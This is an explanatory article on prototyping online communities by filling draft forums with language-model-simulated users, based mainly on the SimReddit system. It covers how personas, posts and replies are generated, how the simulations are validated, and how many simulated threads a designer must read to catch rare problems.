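# Testing social platform designs on simulated users before launch

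## Why design problems appear after launch, and how designers test for them now

Anyone who sets up an online community, from a hobby forum to a whole social network, decides its purpose, its rules, who moderates it and in what order posts appear. These decisions shape how members treat one another, but the designer usually sees the effect only after the members have arrived. To see likely effects earlier, the designer can fill a draft of the community with simulated users, whose posts a language model writes. The designer reads the posts, changes the draft and fills it again. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) introduced this technique and called such a populated draft a social simulacrum.

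Suppose twenty friends spend a month trying out a forum where people ask for help with home repairs. Questions get answers, nobody mocks beginners, and the only rule, "be helpful", needs no explanation because all twenty understand it in roughly the same way. Then the forum opens to the public and grows to twenty thousand members. Some enjoy mocking beginners, and plumbers post adverts disguised as answers. A few members give confident and dangerous advice about wiring, sincerely believing they are being helpful. The founder has no moderators or procedure for removing posts, and the rule is too vague for anyone to apply.

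The month of testing showed the founder how twenty friends behaved on the platform, but very little about how strangers would. Park and colleagues give three reasons. Trolling may never arise in a close group. Members who share an understanding of good behaviour don't need anyone to state or enforce the rules, so the rules go untested. And a small group of similar people posts only a small part of the range of material that a larger public would.

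Small tests miss some problems because the people who cause them are rare. If one person in five hundred is a troll (an invented figure), a random group of twenty has a 96% chance of containing none, while a platform with twenty thousand members will have about forty. A test among friends is even less likely to include a troll, because friends are not a random group.

A designer can't fix this just by inviting more people, because an empty platform gives nobody a reason to come. This is called the cold start problem. In *Prototyping Social Computing Systems*, a lecture for students at the University of Washington, Zhang (2023) compares it to a car engine that is too cold to start and can't warm up until it does. She advises starting with a small, dense group of people who already know each other, and being ready to supply the first activity by hand, as Reddit's founders did with many fake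 accounts. This is sensible advice for getting a community going, but it makes the test worse, because the design's problems don't show up in a dense group of acquaintances.

The relaunch of Digg, a link-sharing site founded in 2004, is a recent example. The company ran a closed trial for months, opened the site to everyone on January 14, 2026 and, according to TechSpot (2026), shut it down on March 14. Spammers had arrived within hours of the launch, attracted by the weight that Google still gave to links from Digg. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, who wrote that the team banned tens of thousands of accounts and that "None of it was enough." The team had expected bots and planned defences, but it misjudged how many would come, how capable they were and how fast they would find the site. A closed trial could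 hardly have corrected that. Simulated users might not have done much better, because although a simulated spammer can remind a team that spam exists, the designer sets the number of spammers in the simulation.

### The tests that exist

In most software design, the standard early test is a rough mock-up of the screens, often on paper, but this tests the wrong thing for a social system. In Zhang's example, a service sends a teaching assistant to any student who asks for help. Whether students can find the button matters less than whether they will ask and whether an assistant will go. Zhang therefore recommends faking the service for a day with tools that people already have, by sending the text messages by hand. Researchers call this piggyback prototyping. *Revisiting Piggyback Prototyping* (Epstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which draws on about 50 papers that use the method, describes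 building a new system from scratch as a lot of technical work for uncertain value. A piggyback prototype shows whether real people want the service in their ordinary surroundings, but it involves few of them, and Park and colleagues note that recruiting even those few remains hard.

Large platforms have a much stronger method, the A/B test, which shows one version of a design to a random share of users and another version to the rest. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (Grüning and Kamin, 2025) collects results from tests on live platforms. When Twitter asked people to reconsider a tweet containing harmful language before posting it, offensive tweets fell by 6%. A similar prompt from OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections, raised the number of civil comments by 12.5%. On Reddit's science forum, a pinned note about the rules made newcomers more likely to follow them and more willing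 to post. Live tests also show when a design fails. On Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, hiding offensive comments without telling their writers did not measurably change how people behaved.

These are effects on real people, and no other method gives better evidence about the platform in question. But the method requires a platform that already has users. Park and colleagues point out that it suits a small number of large platforms, and mostly for minor changes after launch. Outside researchers rarely get access. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to experiment on social media, adds that platforms typically keep their experiments to themselves and don't tell users that they are part of one. The commentary *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* also warns that a later change to the platform may invalidate the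 findings.

Researchers without a platform can build a fake one with *The Truman Platform*, free software from Cornell's Social Media Lab. Each participant browses what looks like a working social network and believes the other users are fellow participants, but the researchers have scripted every other account, post, like and notification. Everyone gets the same events apart from the feature under test, so another team can repeat the study exactly.

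In 2018, Dominic DiFranzo and colleagues used a site of this kind, an Instagram-like site for food called EatSnap.Love, to study bystanders to bullying. Nearly 300 participants came across four bullying messages, among them "Your life is sad, look at what you eat." Some participants also saw how large the audience for a post was and got notices that others would know what they had read. According to the university's announcement on Newswise, those participants intervened more often, and the researchers thought this was because they felt more responsible for reporting the abuse.

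The study clearly shows what one person does when faced with a bully, but because its script can't react much, it doesn't show what happens to a community in which many people start flagging. A newer tool from the same university, Cornell DesignAI Group's *Truman Agents*, makes the script more flexible by letting AI play the bully, the victim or the bystanders while several human participants respond. The tool still needs human participants and exposes them to abuse.

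Researchers can use a browser extension to change what volunteers see on a real platform. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days without the company's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Across the five feeds, the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

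The extension worked only on desktop computers, though most people read social media on their phones. A more serious limit is that it changes the feed for a few thousand scattered readers, while the people who write posts keep writing for the old feed. If a platform made the change for all its users, writers would presumably adapt, and Stray and colleagues say their design can't estimate this. They expect the adaptation to strengthen the effect, which is plausible but untested. An extension also needs an existing feed to work on, so it can't help someone planning a new community.

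Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose another option, a field experiment on an open platform such as Bluesky. Outsiders can build their own versions of some parts of Bluesky, including the feed, the app and the labels on posts. A researcher can publish an altered part, wait for users to adopt it or invite them to, ask for their consent when they do, and compare them with people who keep the standard version. *Paper Skygest* (2026), an account of a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers, notes that extensions can often only reorder posts the platform has already selected, whereas a custom feed can control which posts are selected. Researchers can change only the parts that Bluesky leaves open, and participants still talk to people outside the experiment, so effects spread from one group to the other.

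The methods also differ in what they demand and in who bears the risk.

| Test | What it takes | Who can run it | Risk to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recruited group | A working draft and some goodwill | Anyone | Slight |
| Piggyback prototype | An organiser's time, little or no code | Anyone | Slight, among people who know each other |
| A/B test | A large user base and engineers | The platform, sometimes with invited academics or moderators | An untested design reaches people who may not know of the test |
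| Mock platform | A scripted site and recruited, often paid, participants | Research teams | Deception, and sometimes exposure to abuse, within a study people agreed to join |
| Browser extension | Software for each platform, with constant upkeep | Independent researchers | Volunteers hand over a record of what they see |
| Open-platform experiment | Technical skill and servers, though tools exist for building feeds without code | Independent researchers | Volunteers consent, but effects can spread to their contacts |

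None of these methods lets the founder of the repair forum see how twenty thousand strangers would use it before they join. Park and colleagues cite an earlier count in which research on social systems had twenty times fewer contributions on prototyping than human-computer interaction research as a whole.

### Users made of text

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text it is given, called the prompt. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for an original social media post with no further detail, they mostly got generic updates about life and advertisements. So the prompt also includes a persona, which is a short description of the person the model should play, such as "a retired electrician who has no patience with beginners", along with what that person can see, perhaps the forum's rules and the latest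 post. The model's continuation becomes that person's reply. A model with a persona makes one simulated user, and many simulated users in a closed copy of the forum make a simulated platform. The model picks words partly at random, so each complete execution of the simulation, called a run, comes out differently.

Simulated users might be useful because the model's training text includes years of real social media conversation, in which people console each other, argue about rules, go off topic, sell things and bully. A model that has learned from these conversations can produce any of those behaviors. In an example from Park and colleagues, a student is stuck on a research paper. A simulated professor encourages the student, and a simulated troll advises the student to consider a different field. The troll's reply would be a defect in most products, but Park and colleagues consider it "a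 feature, not a bug" because designers want to see such behavior before launch.

Researchers were simulating societies long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, many individuals follow rules that the researcher writes, and the researcher watches for patterns that the rules don't spell out, such as a rumour that spreads to everyone or a network that splits into camps. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a warning label slows false news. In the older kind of model, each individual might share an unlabelled post three times in ten and a labelled one once in ten. The label's effect on a single reader is then an assumption, but one that anyone can see and dispute. When language models play the users, each simulated user reads the post and the label and decides whether to share. The researcher no longer has to invent the two rates, but can't look them up in the model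 either. Condom-Tibau and colleagues make the related point that the behaviour now comes from models with billions of parameters, whose workings researchers only partly understand.

In their comparison, the five researchers give simulation top marks for control and scale but a low mark for realism. It harms no one, because no real people take part. The marks are the researchers' own judgement, though the low mark for realism would be hard to dispute.

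### Showing, ranking and predicting

How much the low mark matters depends on what the designer wants to know. The least demanding use of a simulation is to show what could happen. If one simulated plumber disguises an advert as an answer, the founder can write a rule about adverts, and if no real plumber ever tries it, the rule will have wasted only a few minutes. For this use, the simulated thread only has to be recognisable to people who know such communities and show something the founder had missed. Park and colleagues claim only that their technique can show what could happen. A run without adverts is not evidence that real users won't post them.

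Ranking alternatives is more demanding. A designer with two drafts of the rules wants to know which will produce less abuse. If all simulated users are too polite, both drafts will look too good, but their order may still be right. The order becomes unreliable when the error depends on the design. For instance, if simulated users obey written rules more readily than people do, the simulation will favor whichever draft has more rules. Only a comparison with designs that real people have already tried can settle whether a simulation ranks them correctly, and such comparisons are scarce. Two of the feeds that Stray and colleagues tested moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Only that one reduced hostility between parties by a statistically significant amount, but the trial, which ran for six months with thousands of participants, could not establish that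 it worked better than the other. The trial therefore cannot be used to check how a simulation ranks the two feeds.

Predicting means saying how large an effect will be on a given platform over a given time. This requires validation, which means comparing a simulation's output with what real people did, and the effects must match in size as well as order. In the same trial, averaged over the five feeds, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Anyone who had checked a simulation against Facebook and then used it to forecast X would have got the direction wrong. Validation is even harder for the founder of a new forum, who has no past behaviour to check against and would have to use another community's data and guess how similar the two are.

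## How a community's description becomes simulated members and conversations

Park and colleagues built a web tool, SimReddit, to try out their technique on subreddits, Reddit's topic communities. Someone who starts a subreddit can't change how Reddit orders posts, but can choose the community's purpose, its rules and whom to invite. SimReddit takes those choices as input and returns a page that looks like a busy subreddit, with posts and replies written by GPT-3. The steps that turn the input into this page are simple enough to follow by hand, and they determine much of what can appear in the simulation.

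The goal of one community in their paper is "sharing your psychotherapy stories and questions". Its rules forbid encouraging suicide, attacking therapy, trolling, incivility and self-marketing. The designer also supplies personas, ten by default, each with a name and a short phrase. Two members of this community are Layla Li, a college student studying to be a social worker, and Tom Cheng, a recovering addict who likes to spot bad therapists.

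A community's goal mostly determines what its simulated members talk about. Park and colleagues placed the same persona, a fan of the street artist Banksy, in two communities. In the modern art community, she gushed about seeing an original in a London station. In the community for politics and social commentary, she explained that his work makes people question the world around them.

### Ten personas become a thousand

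Ten personas are too few to simulate a forum, so SimReddit uses GPT-3 to generate more. It lists the ten in a prompt, one per line, and GPT-3 continues the list. This technique, in which a model continues a pattern from a few examples, is called few-shot prompting. For a community about international affairs, one designer's list included a diplomat, a professor, several students and a newspaper's policy expert. GPT-3 added a doctoral student with a focus on international economics and a professor at a state university. By default, SimReddit continues until it has 1,000 personas.

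The new personas resemble the old ones by design. Seeds who like bird-watching and hiking produce members who like camping and fishing. This saves the designer a lot of writing, but a type of person missing from the ten seeds tends to be missing from the thousand members too. If all ten seeds for the psychotherapy forum are patients and students, a supplement seller is unlikely to appear. The number of trolls in the thousand also depends on the ten seeds and on how GPT-3 continues lists.

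The personas cover interests, jobs and temperament. The model can handle gender and race, but the interface has no place to enter them because persona researchers warn that demographic descriptions encourage stereotyping.

### The prompt for a post

To write a post, SimReddit builds a prompt around one persona. For a persona named Layla, the prompt begins with a sentence describing her. The next sentence presents the rules as a description of the comments she shares, which are not encouraging suicide, not anti-therapy, not trolling and so on. The last line introduces a headline that Layla posted to an online forum for psychotherapy stories and questions. The prompt ends where the headline should start, and GPT-3 writes the headline.

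Park and colleagues used a base version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, so on its own it keeps writing long after the comment has ended. They solved this with HTML, the code behind web pages, which uses a pair of tags to mark where a piece of text begins and ends. The prompt finishes with an opening tag containing labels that identify the coming text as a Reddit headline, name its topic and repeat some of the rules. Because GPT-3's training text included many web pages, it tends to write a headline followed by the closing tag, and SimReddit cuts it off there. For Layla, the result was a cheerful post that began "My experience with therapy has been amazing" and encouraged everyone to try it.

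SimReddit puts the community's rules in every member's prompt, whereas many people on a real forum never read the rules in the sidebar. Park and colleagues intend the rules as nudges and don't expect every simulated user to obey them, but their effect can be strong. In one example, a persona described as "a bully and a troll" calls impressionist painters a bunch of idiots. With the rule "be kind" added to the prompt, the same persona says it doesn't like them too much but can see why others might. Few real bullies would change that easily, so if a designer adds a rule and abuse drops, the drop at least partly reflects how GPT-3 responds to the wording of the prompt.

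### Replies by coin toss

SimReddit adds replies to a thread one at a time. For each thread, it draws a reply probability from a normal distribution centred on 0.65, so that some threads run longer than others. It adds each new reply with that probability, and the thread ends the first time it doesn't add one. It also stops at about eight replies, because a longer conversation would take the designer too long to read. Half the time, a new persona writes the reply. Otherwise, someone already in the thread writes it, though nobody speaks twice in a row.

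The prompt for a reply is much like the prompt for a post, but adds the conversation so far. It describes Tom, lists the rules, reproduces the thread with each speaker's name, and ends with an opening tag whose labels set a 200-word limit and repeat the rules. If the thread is too long for the prompt, which can hold roughly 8,000 characters, SimReddit drops the earliest posts.

In the paper's example of this step, Layla has written a different, much bleaker post about antidepressants and wanting to die. Tom replies, "I'm sorry to hear that you felt that way," and adds that "it" can help people with depression, without making clear what "it" is. The sympathy is plausible, but little in the reply suggests a man who watches for bad therapists. WhatIf reruns this step with a different speaker, and Multiverse reruns it with only the randomness changed.

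A little arithmetic shows what the coin does to a forum. Assume that every reply needs a success, including the first, and that the probability is exactly 0.65. A thread then gets at least one reply with probability 0.65, at least two with probability 0.65², and so on up to eight. The average number of replies is the sum of these:

0.65 + 0.65² + 0.65³ + … + 0.65⁸ ≈ 1.8

About 35% of posts get no reply, and only 3% of threads reach eight replies. Park and colleagues don't specify whether the first reply is automatic, which would raise the average from 1.8 replies to about 2.8. They also don't specify how much the probability of a reply varies between threads, but a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the 1.8 average only to just under 2.

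SimReddit therefore can't produce a pile-on in which fifty people turn on one member. Removing the limit of eight would hardly help, because with a 0.65 chance of success each time, fifty successes in a row would occur less than once in two billion threads. Even a thread that reaches the limit averages only five or six participants, including the person who started it.

A more serious problem is that the chance of a reply in SimReddit is the same whatever the post contains. Simulated members don't decide whether to reply, so a furious accusation against a named therapist gets as many replies, on average, as a remark about parking at the clinic. The simulation therefore can't help the founder of a psychotherapy forum predict which posts will draw many replies.

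Short threads are realistic. In the Reddit data behind *Modelling Online Comment Threads from their Start* (2019), more than 83% of threads had fewer than 10 comments. But SimReddit lacks the longer ones. *Analyzing behavioral trends in community driven discussion platforms like Reddit* (2018) reports averages of 7.3 comments per post in one year and 15.3 in another, and the largest threads in the busier year had more than 20,000. According to *Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards* (2018), the share of Reddit discussions with more than x comments falls roughly as x to the power −1.7. On that curve, about one in fifty threads with more than 8 comments has more than 80. Those few threads presumably create a large part of moderators' work.

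Simulated members also can't vote, like or share, so no post becomes more popular than another. There is no feed that shows a post to some members and not others. Members have no memory that outlasts a thread, so Layla can't hold a grudge against Tom or recognise him the next day. There are also no images, which would be most of the content in a community for sharing pictures of people's flats. Park and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could simulate likes if the software asked it, for example, whether a Roger Federer fan would like a post about Federer winning Wimbledon, but they had not built this.

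### Could people tell the difference?

To test whether the conversations pass for real ones, Park and colleagues chose 50 subreddits created on or after June 11, 2020, the release date of their version of GPT-3, so the model could not have seen them in training. SimReddit used each subreddit's goal and rules to write conversations from scratch. The researchers told participants to browse up to two pages of the subreddit, then showed them a real conversation next to an artificial one and asked them to pick the real one. Each participant made two comparisons per subreddit, 100 in all, which took about an hour.

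The 200 participants formed four groups of 50, which differed only in where the artificial conversations came from. One group saw SimReddit's normal output. Two saw output from cut-down versions, one without the goal and rules and the other without personas. The fourth saw conversations that paid crowdworkers had written in shared documents while posing as members of the subreddit.

| Source of the artificial conversation | Share of comparisons in which participants took it for the real one |
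|---|---|
| SimReddit | 41% |
| SimReddit without personas | 34% |
| Crowdworkers | 32% |
| SimReddit without goal and rules | 21% |

Pure guessing would give 50%. (For the version without personas, Park and colleagues report 34% in their table and 33% in their text.)

Participants' average error rate of 41% was close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they did do better than chance. Individual error rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so with 50 people the average is accurate to within about 3 points, much less than the 9-point gap. Some simulated posts were easy to identify, such as one in which a simulated user disowned an article on their own Facebook wall: "That wasn't me. I had been drugged."

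GPT-3's training text also predated the pandemic, and when Park and colleagues asked it what COVID-19 was, it answered that it was a constitutional amendment in Brazil. It still produced a believable exchange for a community about COVID vaccines, in which one member talks another out of vaccination. The word "vaccination" in the community's goal gave the model enough context. The goal of a community for people with long COVID had no such clue, and Park and colleagues didn't consider the result meaningful.

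The crowdworkers did worse than GPT-3 at imitating community members, but they were mostly strangers to these communities and spent about ten minutes on the task. Their 32% result shows how hard it is to impersonate a forum's regulars at short notice, not that GPT-3 writes more like a human than humans do.

Removing the goal and rules did far more damage than removing the personas. Without a goal, posts were often generic or off-topic, which anyone who had just browsed the subreddit could spot. Personas still matter because they mainly make a thousand members differ from one another, an effect that a test on one conversation at a time can hardly measure.

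The test can't measure how often anything happens. Suppose half the threads on the simulated psychotherapy forum were thank-you notes to therapists, compared with one in twenty on the real forum. Participants could mistake every one of those notes for real, and the simulation would still greatly overstate how common they are. Park and colleagues narrowed the test further by using only real text threads with at least three replies and cutting them off after five, so no participant saw a real thread with no replies, or with fifty.

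*ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap by comparing sets of 150 simulated and 150 real Reddit threads on twelve measures, such as how much comments vary in length, how deep the replies go, how often people disagree and how much wording they share. A simulator passes a measure if two statistical tests detect no difference between the sets. Two sets of real threads pass about 94% of the time. OASIS, a general simulator of social media, passed at most two of the twelve measures for any topic and model tested.

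Yet single threads from OASIS did quite well with human judges. When people saw one next to a real thread about the same post, the majority failed to identify the real one in 61.1% of pairs. (This isn't comparable with SimReddit's 41%, because "cannot distinguish" was a permitted answer and counted as a failure.)

An example in *ThreadBench* shows how both results can be true. Simulated users in OASIS wrote 14 comments under a post asking whether a monitor is better than a TV for gaming. Any one of the comments could have come from a person, but all 14 mention a desk, in five the user says they are late to the debate, and none replies to another comment. In the real thread, about a third of the comments were replies to other comments, including a joke about the jargon.

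Testing whether a simulation produces behavior as often as it occurs in reality requires many runs and a real community for comparison. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 periods of activity on Voat, a site much like Reddit. The comparison covered posting rates, how threads developed, who interacted with whom and how toxic the comments were. SimReddit has not been tested this way.

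### How later systems write posts

SimReddit's results date from 2022, and its model was already two years old. Many later simulations use aligned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and to be helpful and harmless. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains the differences to researchers. An aligned model can respond to a plain request for one comment, so researchers no longer need the trick with the tags. It can also return its answer in JSON, a format that other software can read, or name a function for other software to carry out. This lets a simulated user choose whether to reply, like a post or do nothing, whereas SimReddit used a coin toss. However, aligned models tend to be agreeable, which is a problem when simulating a troll.

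*Retrieval-Augmented Simulacra* (Shimadzu, Utsuro and Kitayama, 2025) keeps SimReddit's sequence of personas, posts and replies but gives the simulated users access to the news. For each post or reply, the model writes ten search queries that suit the persona and the community. The software runs a random selection of them on the website of the Japanese broadcaster NHK and adds summaries of the articles to the prompt. This addresses the problem GPT-3 had with COVID-19. Every persona replies to a thread at random, which replaces SimReddit's coin flip. A thread with more than ten posts accepts no more replies, so a pile-on still can't develop.

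The researchers tried the system on a forum about the Bank of Japan and another about the baseball player Shohei Ohtani. For comparison, they ran a simpler version in which all simulated users received the same three summaries instead of searching individually. In the Ohtani forum, judges who read posts one by one found the simpler version more natural. But when judges read whole threads, they found the version with individual searches the most natural in both forums. This is probably because members who have all read the same three summaries repeat one another, which judges notice only when they read the posts together.

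*Prototyping Digital Social Spaces through Metaphor-Driven Design* (Hong, Di Paola and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which the designer describes a place, such as "a pajama party at 4am", instead of supplying a goal and a list of rules. The system expands the description, selects platform features to match and adds simulated users. A description of a personal bar where people share their daily lives produced a site with separate channels and small chats, while one of a cheerful ballpark produced a site with several feeds and visible networks of contacts. This suits designers who know what atmosphere they want but not which settings would produce it. But the system can only recombine features that platforms already have, such as likes, followers and direct messages, so a designer can't use it to test a new kind of feature.

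Some recent systems plan a thread before writing it, to get its length and shape right. Yu and colleagues built one such generator, ThreadPDG, alongside their benchmark. Its planner, a language model with its own prompt, takes a real Reddit thread as input and outlines the topic of each branch of the new thread. It then plans every comment, in batches of eight. A separate writer is not given the real thread. Its prompt contains a persona, the plan for one comment, the comment it answers, a list of openings already used in other comments, and an instruction not to "sound like an assistant, customer support, or a polished explainer". The software produces up to three drafts and combines their best branches.

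The simulated thread has the same number of comments and the same reply structure as the real one. ThreadPDG passed between 58% and 100% of the twelve measures with two recent models, but only 17% to 42% with the older GPT-4o mini.

*CARD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to discussions of credit cards. The plan in its running example has 37 comments, 12 of which reply directly to the post. After generating all the threads, the software measures how the collection differs from the real one, then rewrites comments until it can no longer detect a difference or has completed seven rounds. With GPT-5.4 mini, this took 89,639 trial rewrites for 150 threads and raised the number of measures passed from 7 to 11 out of 12. The software revises the threads against the same real discussions used for the final score, so a high score shows that the rewriting works but doesn't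 show how well the method would do on discussions it had no access to.

ThreadPDG and CARD both copy the structure of a real discussion thread on the same subject, so the founder of the home-repair forum would have to borrow threads from an established forum. The number of replies would then stay the same however much the founder changed the draft.

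## How designers use replays and rule changes to find problems

A designer can learn from a simulated change only if it can alter the conversation. SimReddit gives designers three ways to explore how conversations might differ. They can edit the community's description and generate all the threads again. With a function called WhatIf, they can keep an existing thread and choose who speaks next, including a moderator. With Multiverse, they can replay one moment of a thread many times to see how differently it might have gone.

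All of these give the designer something to read, which helps because people are bad at imagining how a platform will go wrong. *Designing Youth Social Media through Problem Space Attunement* (2026), which describes a simulator now being built for young people, points out that survey respondents tend to rate all proposed features highly. Interviewees who help design a platform tend to imagine optimistic scenarios and miss the risks. This is understandable, because hardly anyone can predict from a written description how a crowd will behave.

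### Changing the rules

Suppose the founder of the home-repair forum generates 100 threads and finds adverts disguised as answers in six of them. The founder adds a rule against advertising and generates another 100. This time only two threads contain adverts.

The drop may not mean that the rule works. The second batch consists entirely of new threads, and batches can differ by chance. If adverts appear in 4% of threads under either set of rules, two batches of 100 will differ by four or more threads with adverts about one time in five. The drop may also occur because the model readily follows any rule in its prompt, as the bully in the art forum did.

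A simulator can reduce the first of these doubts by holding more of the conversation fixed. COSMOS, the simulator in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), first runs a conversation between simulated users without moderation, then repeats it with moderation added and everything else kept the same. If the second version is calmer, the moderation is the likely reason, though the result still comes from simulated users.

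The founder of a small forum often learns more from reading the new threads than from counting them. With the rule in place, a simulated plumber might recommend a brand of sealant that his own shop sells, or end a good answer with a phone number. The founder has to decide whether each of these breaks the rule, and can then reword it.

### Choosing who speaks next

WhatIf is for exploring how a particular kind of person might reply in a thread. The founder picks a point in the conversation, perhaps just after a beginner has asked how to replace a wall socket, and describes the next speaker. The software keeps the conversation up to that point and prompts the model to write that person's reply.

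If the new persona is a confident amateur, it might reply that there's no need to switch off the power for such a small job. The amateur means well and is arguably following the rule "be helpful", so the founder learns that the forum needs a separate rule about dangerous work, and perhaps someone qualified to enforce it. A troll would have revealed a different problem.

The founder can also insert a moderator's reply to see how the simulated member responds. The model could have written many other responses, so a moderation policy based on just one would depend on luck.

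### Replaying the same moment

Multiverse generates several continuations of a conversation from the same point. In an example from Park and colleagues, a moderator on a machine-learning forum warns a member. The member apologises in one continuation, is defiant in another, and shrugs off the warning in a third.

A designer who had seen only the apology might conclude that a warning is all the forum needs. The defiant reply shows that moderators also need a penalty that works without the member's cooperation, such as a temporary ban. The shrug is more awkward because the member neither refuses to comply nor shows any sign of changing. Moderators could keep a record of warnings and agree in advance what happens after the second or third. Designers can prepare for these reactions without knowing which is most common, because all of them will probably occur if the forum lasts long enough.

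A few replays can miss a reaction. If the model writes a defiant reply one time in five, five replays have a 67% chance of including at least one, and ten replays have an 89% chance. Ten replays are therefore enough to show most of the common reactions, but far too few to measure how common each one is. If two of the ten replies are defiant, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 56% (the 95% confidence interval). More replays would give a better estimate of the model's rate, but they would not show how often real members defy a moderator.

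Moderators often also want to know whether the warning did any good. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), a workshop paper on moderation policy, argues that believable threads don't answer this, because it is a question about cause. The designer also needs to replay the same moment without the warning and compare the results. Suppose the member apologises in six of ten replays after a warning, and in five of ten when the moderator stays silent. Then most of the apologies have little to do with the warning, however convincing each one is.

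### Sixteen designers try it

Park and colleagues asked 16 designers to use SimReddit. Each designer drafted a new subreddit by writing its goal, rules and a first set of personas, then read the threads that SimReddit generated from the draft. The designers could then revise their drafts and generate new threads. Fifteen of the 16 revised their design, and ten were largely pleased with the new version. One problem that came up was harassment of minorities.

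Fourteen of the 16 designers found the output generally realistic, and 15 spotted parts that they thought unlikely, so at least 13 did both. Evidently a designer doesn't have to believe every thread to find the batch useful. But designers had to decide for themselves which threads were unlikely, using the same knowledge they had relied on for the first draft. A designer who has never moderated a large forum could easily dismiss a real danger as a glitch in the model.

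The result is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of it was due to the simulation. Most people who return to a draft after an hour find something to change. Experienced moderators could also write a one-page checklist of questions, such as who will try to sell things, whom people will harass, and what happens when someone ignores a warning. That list might have prompted the same revisions with very little effort. Park and colleagues didn't give any designers a checklist, so we can't tell from their study. They also didn't follow any of the communities after launch, so nobody knows whether the revised designs worked better than the originals would have, or whether real members would have caused the problems that designers fixed.

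Ten designers liked their second version, but this is even weaker evidence, because GPT-3 wrote the simulated threads they saw with the new rules in every prompt.

### A comparison from survey design

In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) made the missing kind of comparison in a neighbouring field, survey and experiment design. Their tool creates 50 personas who answer a researcher's draft questionnaire. It collects the reasoning that the model writes before each answer and uses this, more than the answers themselves, to look for questions that different personas understand differently.

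One draft question asked how often people had come across content made with AI in the past 30 days. A persona who knew little about AI reasoned that it might not be good at recognising such content, and answered "rarely". A persona who knew a lot reasoned that it would notice more, and answered "often". The answers therefore depended on both how much AI content people had seen and how well they could spot it. The tool suggested asking how often people had come across content they *believed* was made with AI.

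Hazra and colleagues compared the tool's criticisms with those from a pilot with real people and those from a model that read the design without simulating anyone. The simulation added the most, producing good criticisms that the other two had missed. Twelve researchers then used the tool on their own studies and found it useful. Its criticisms often matched problems they had otherwise found only through human pilots or further interviews.

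A question that can be read in several incompatible ways is a bad question, whoever came up with the readings, so the tool's personas don't have to be accurate for their disagreement to be informative. A forum's founder can apply the same reasoning to a rule such as "be helpful". If one simulated member thinks the rule allows amateurs to give wiring advice and another thinks it doesn't, the founder should rewrite it without first checking how realistic either member is.

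The comparison with survey questions holds only partly, because people read a survey question individually, while many of a forum's problems come from how people react to one another. For those problems, it matters a great deal whether simulated members react as real people do, and nobody has yet shown that simulated threads work better than a good checklist.

### How many threads should a designer read?

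Even a good simulation can only reveal a problem in a thread that the designer actually reads. Say that a behaviour appears in a share *q* of the threads that the simulation generates. The chance that one thread lacks it is 1 − *q*. If threads are independent, the chance that *n* threads all lack it is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

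For a behaviour that appears in 1% of threads, this gives:

| Threads read | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If a problem appears in one thread in 100, a founder who reads 100 threads will miss it more than a third of the time. As a rule of thumb, a founder must read about 3/*q* threads to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, where *q* is the share of threads in which it appears. For a behaviour that appears in one thread in 1,000, that means reading about 3,000 threads, which takes 50 hours at one minute each.

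By the same rule, if the founder reads 100 threads and sees no dangerous wiring advice, the simulation could still be producing it in up to about 3% of threads. On a forum with 1,000 new threads a week, 3% would be 30 weekly cases if real members behaved like the simulated ones.

Readers can also easily overlook a single link to a shop, or an insult that only insiders understand. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of threads and the founder notices only half of the cases, the chance of catching it in 300 threads drops from 95% to 78%.

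Threads in SimReddit are probably less independent than the formula assumes, because all the threads in a batch draw on the same thousand personas, which are generated from ten seeds. Suppose that GPT-3 creates supplement sellers in half of the populations it expands from those seeds, and that they appear in 2% of the threads in those populations. Averaged over many populations, they appear in 1% of threads, as before. But a founder who reads 300 threads from a single population has only about a 50% chance of seeing a supplement seller, because half of the populations have none. If the founder instead generates ten populations and reads 30 threads from each, the chance rises to about 92% for the same amount of reading. So it is better to regenerate the personas several times than to keep reading threads from the same ones.

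If *q* is zero, the formula gives zero for any *n*, so reading more doesn't help. *q* can be zero for several reasons. The software may make a behaviour impossible, as SimReddit does with vote-buying and pile-ons. The model may not have learned the behaviour, such as a scam that appeared after its training. Its developers may also have trained it to avoid certain language. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, even an uncensored model chosen to write offensive posts leaned towards safe language.

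The founder can't tell these cases apart from behaviour that is merely rare by looking at the simulated threads alone. 300 polite threads could come from a well-designed forum, from chance, or from a model that tends not to write rude posts.

### Asking for a troll

With WhatIf, the founder can put a troll into any thread instead of waiting for one to turn up. If the model can write a convincing troll, a handful of attempts will show what trolling might look like on this forum. A troll among home-repair enthusiasts might give a beginner instructions that are certain to flood the kitchen, without using any rude words. A filter for bad language would miss this, and the founder might not have thought of it.

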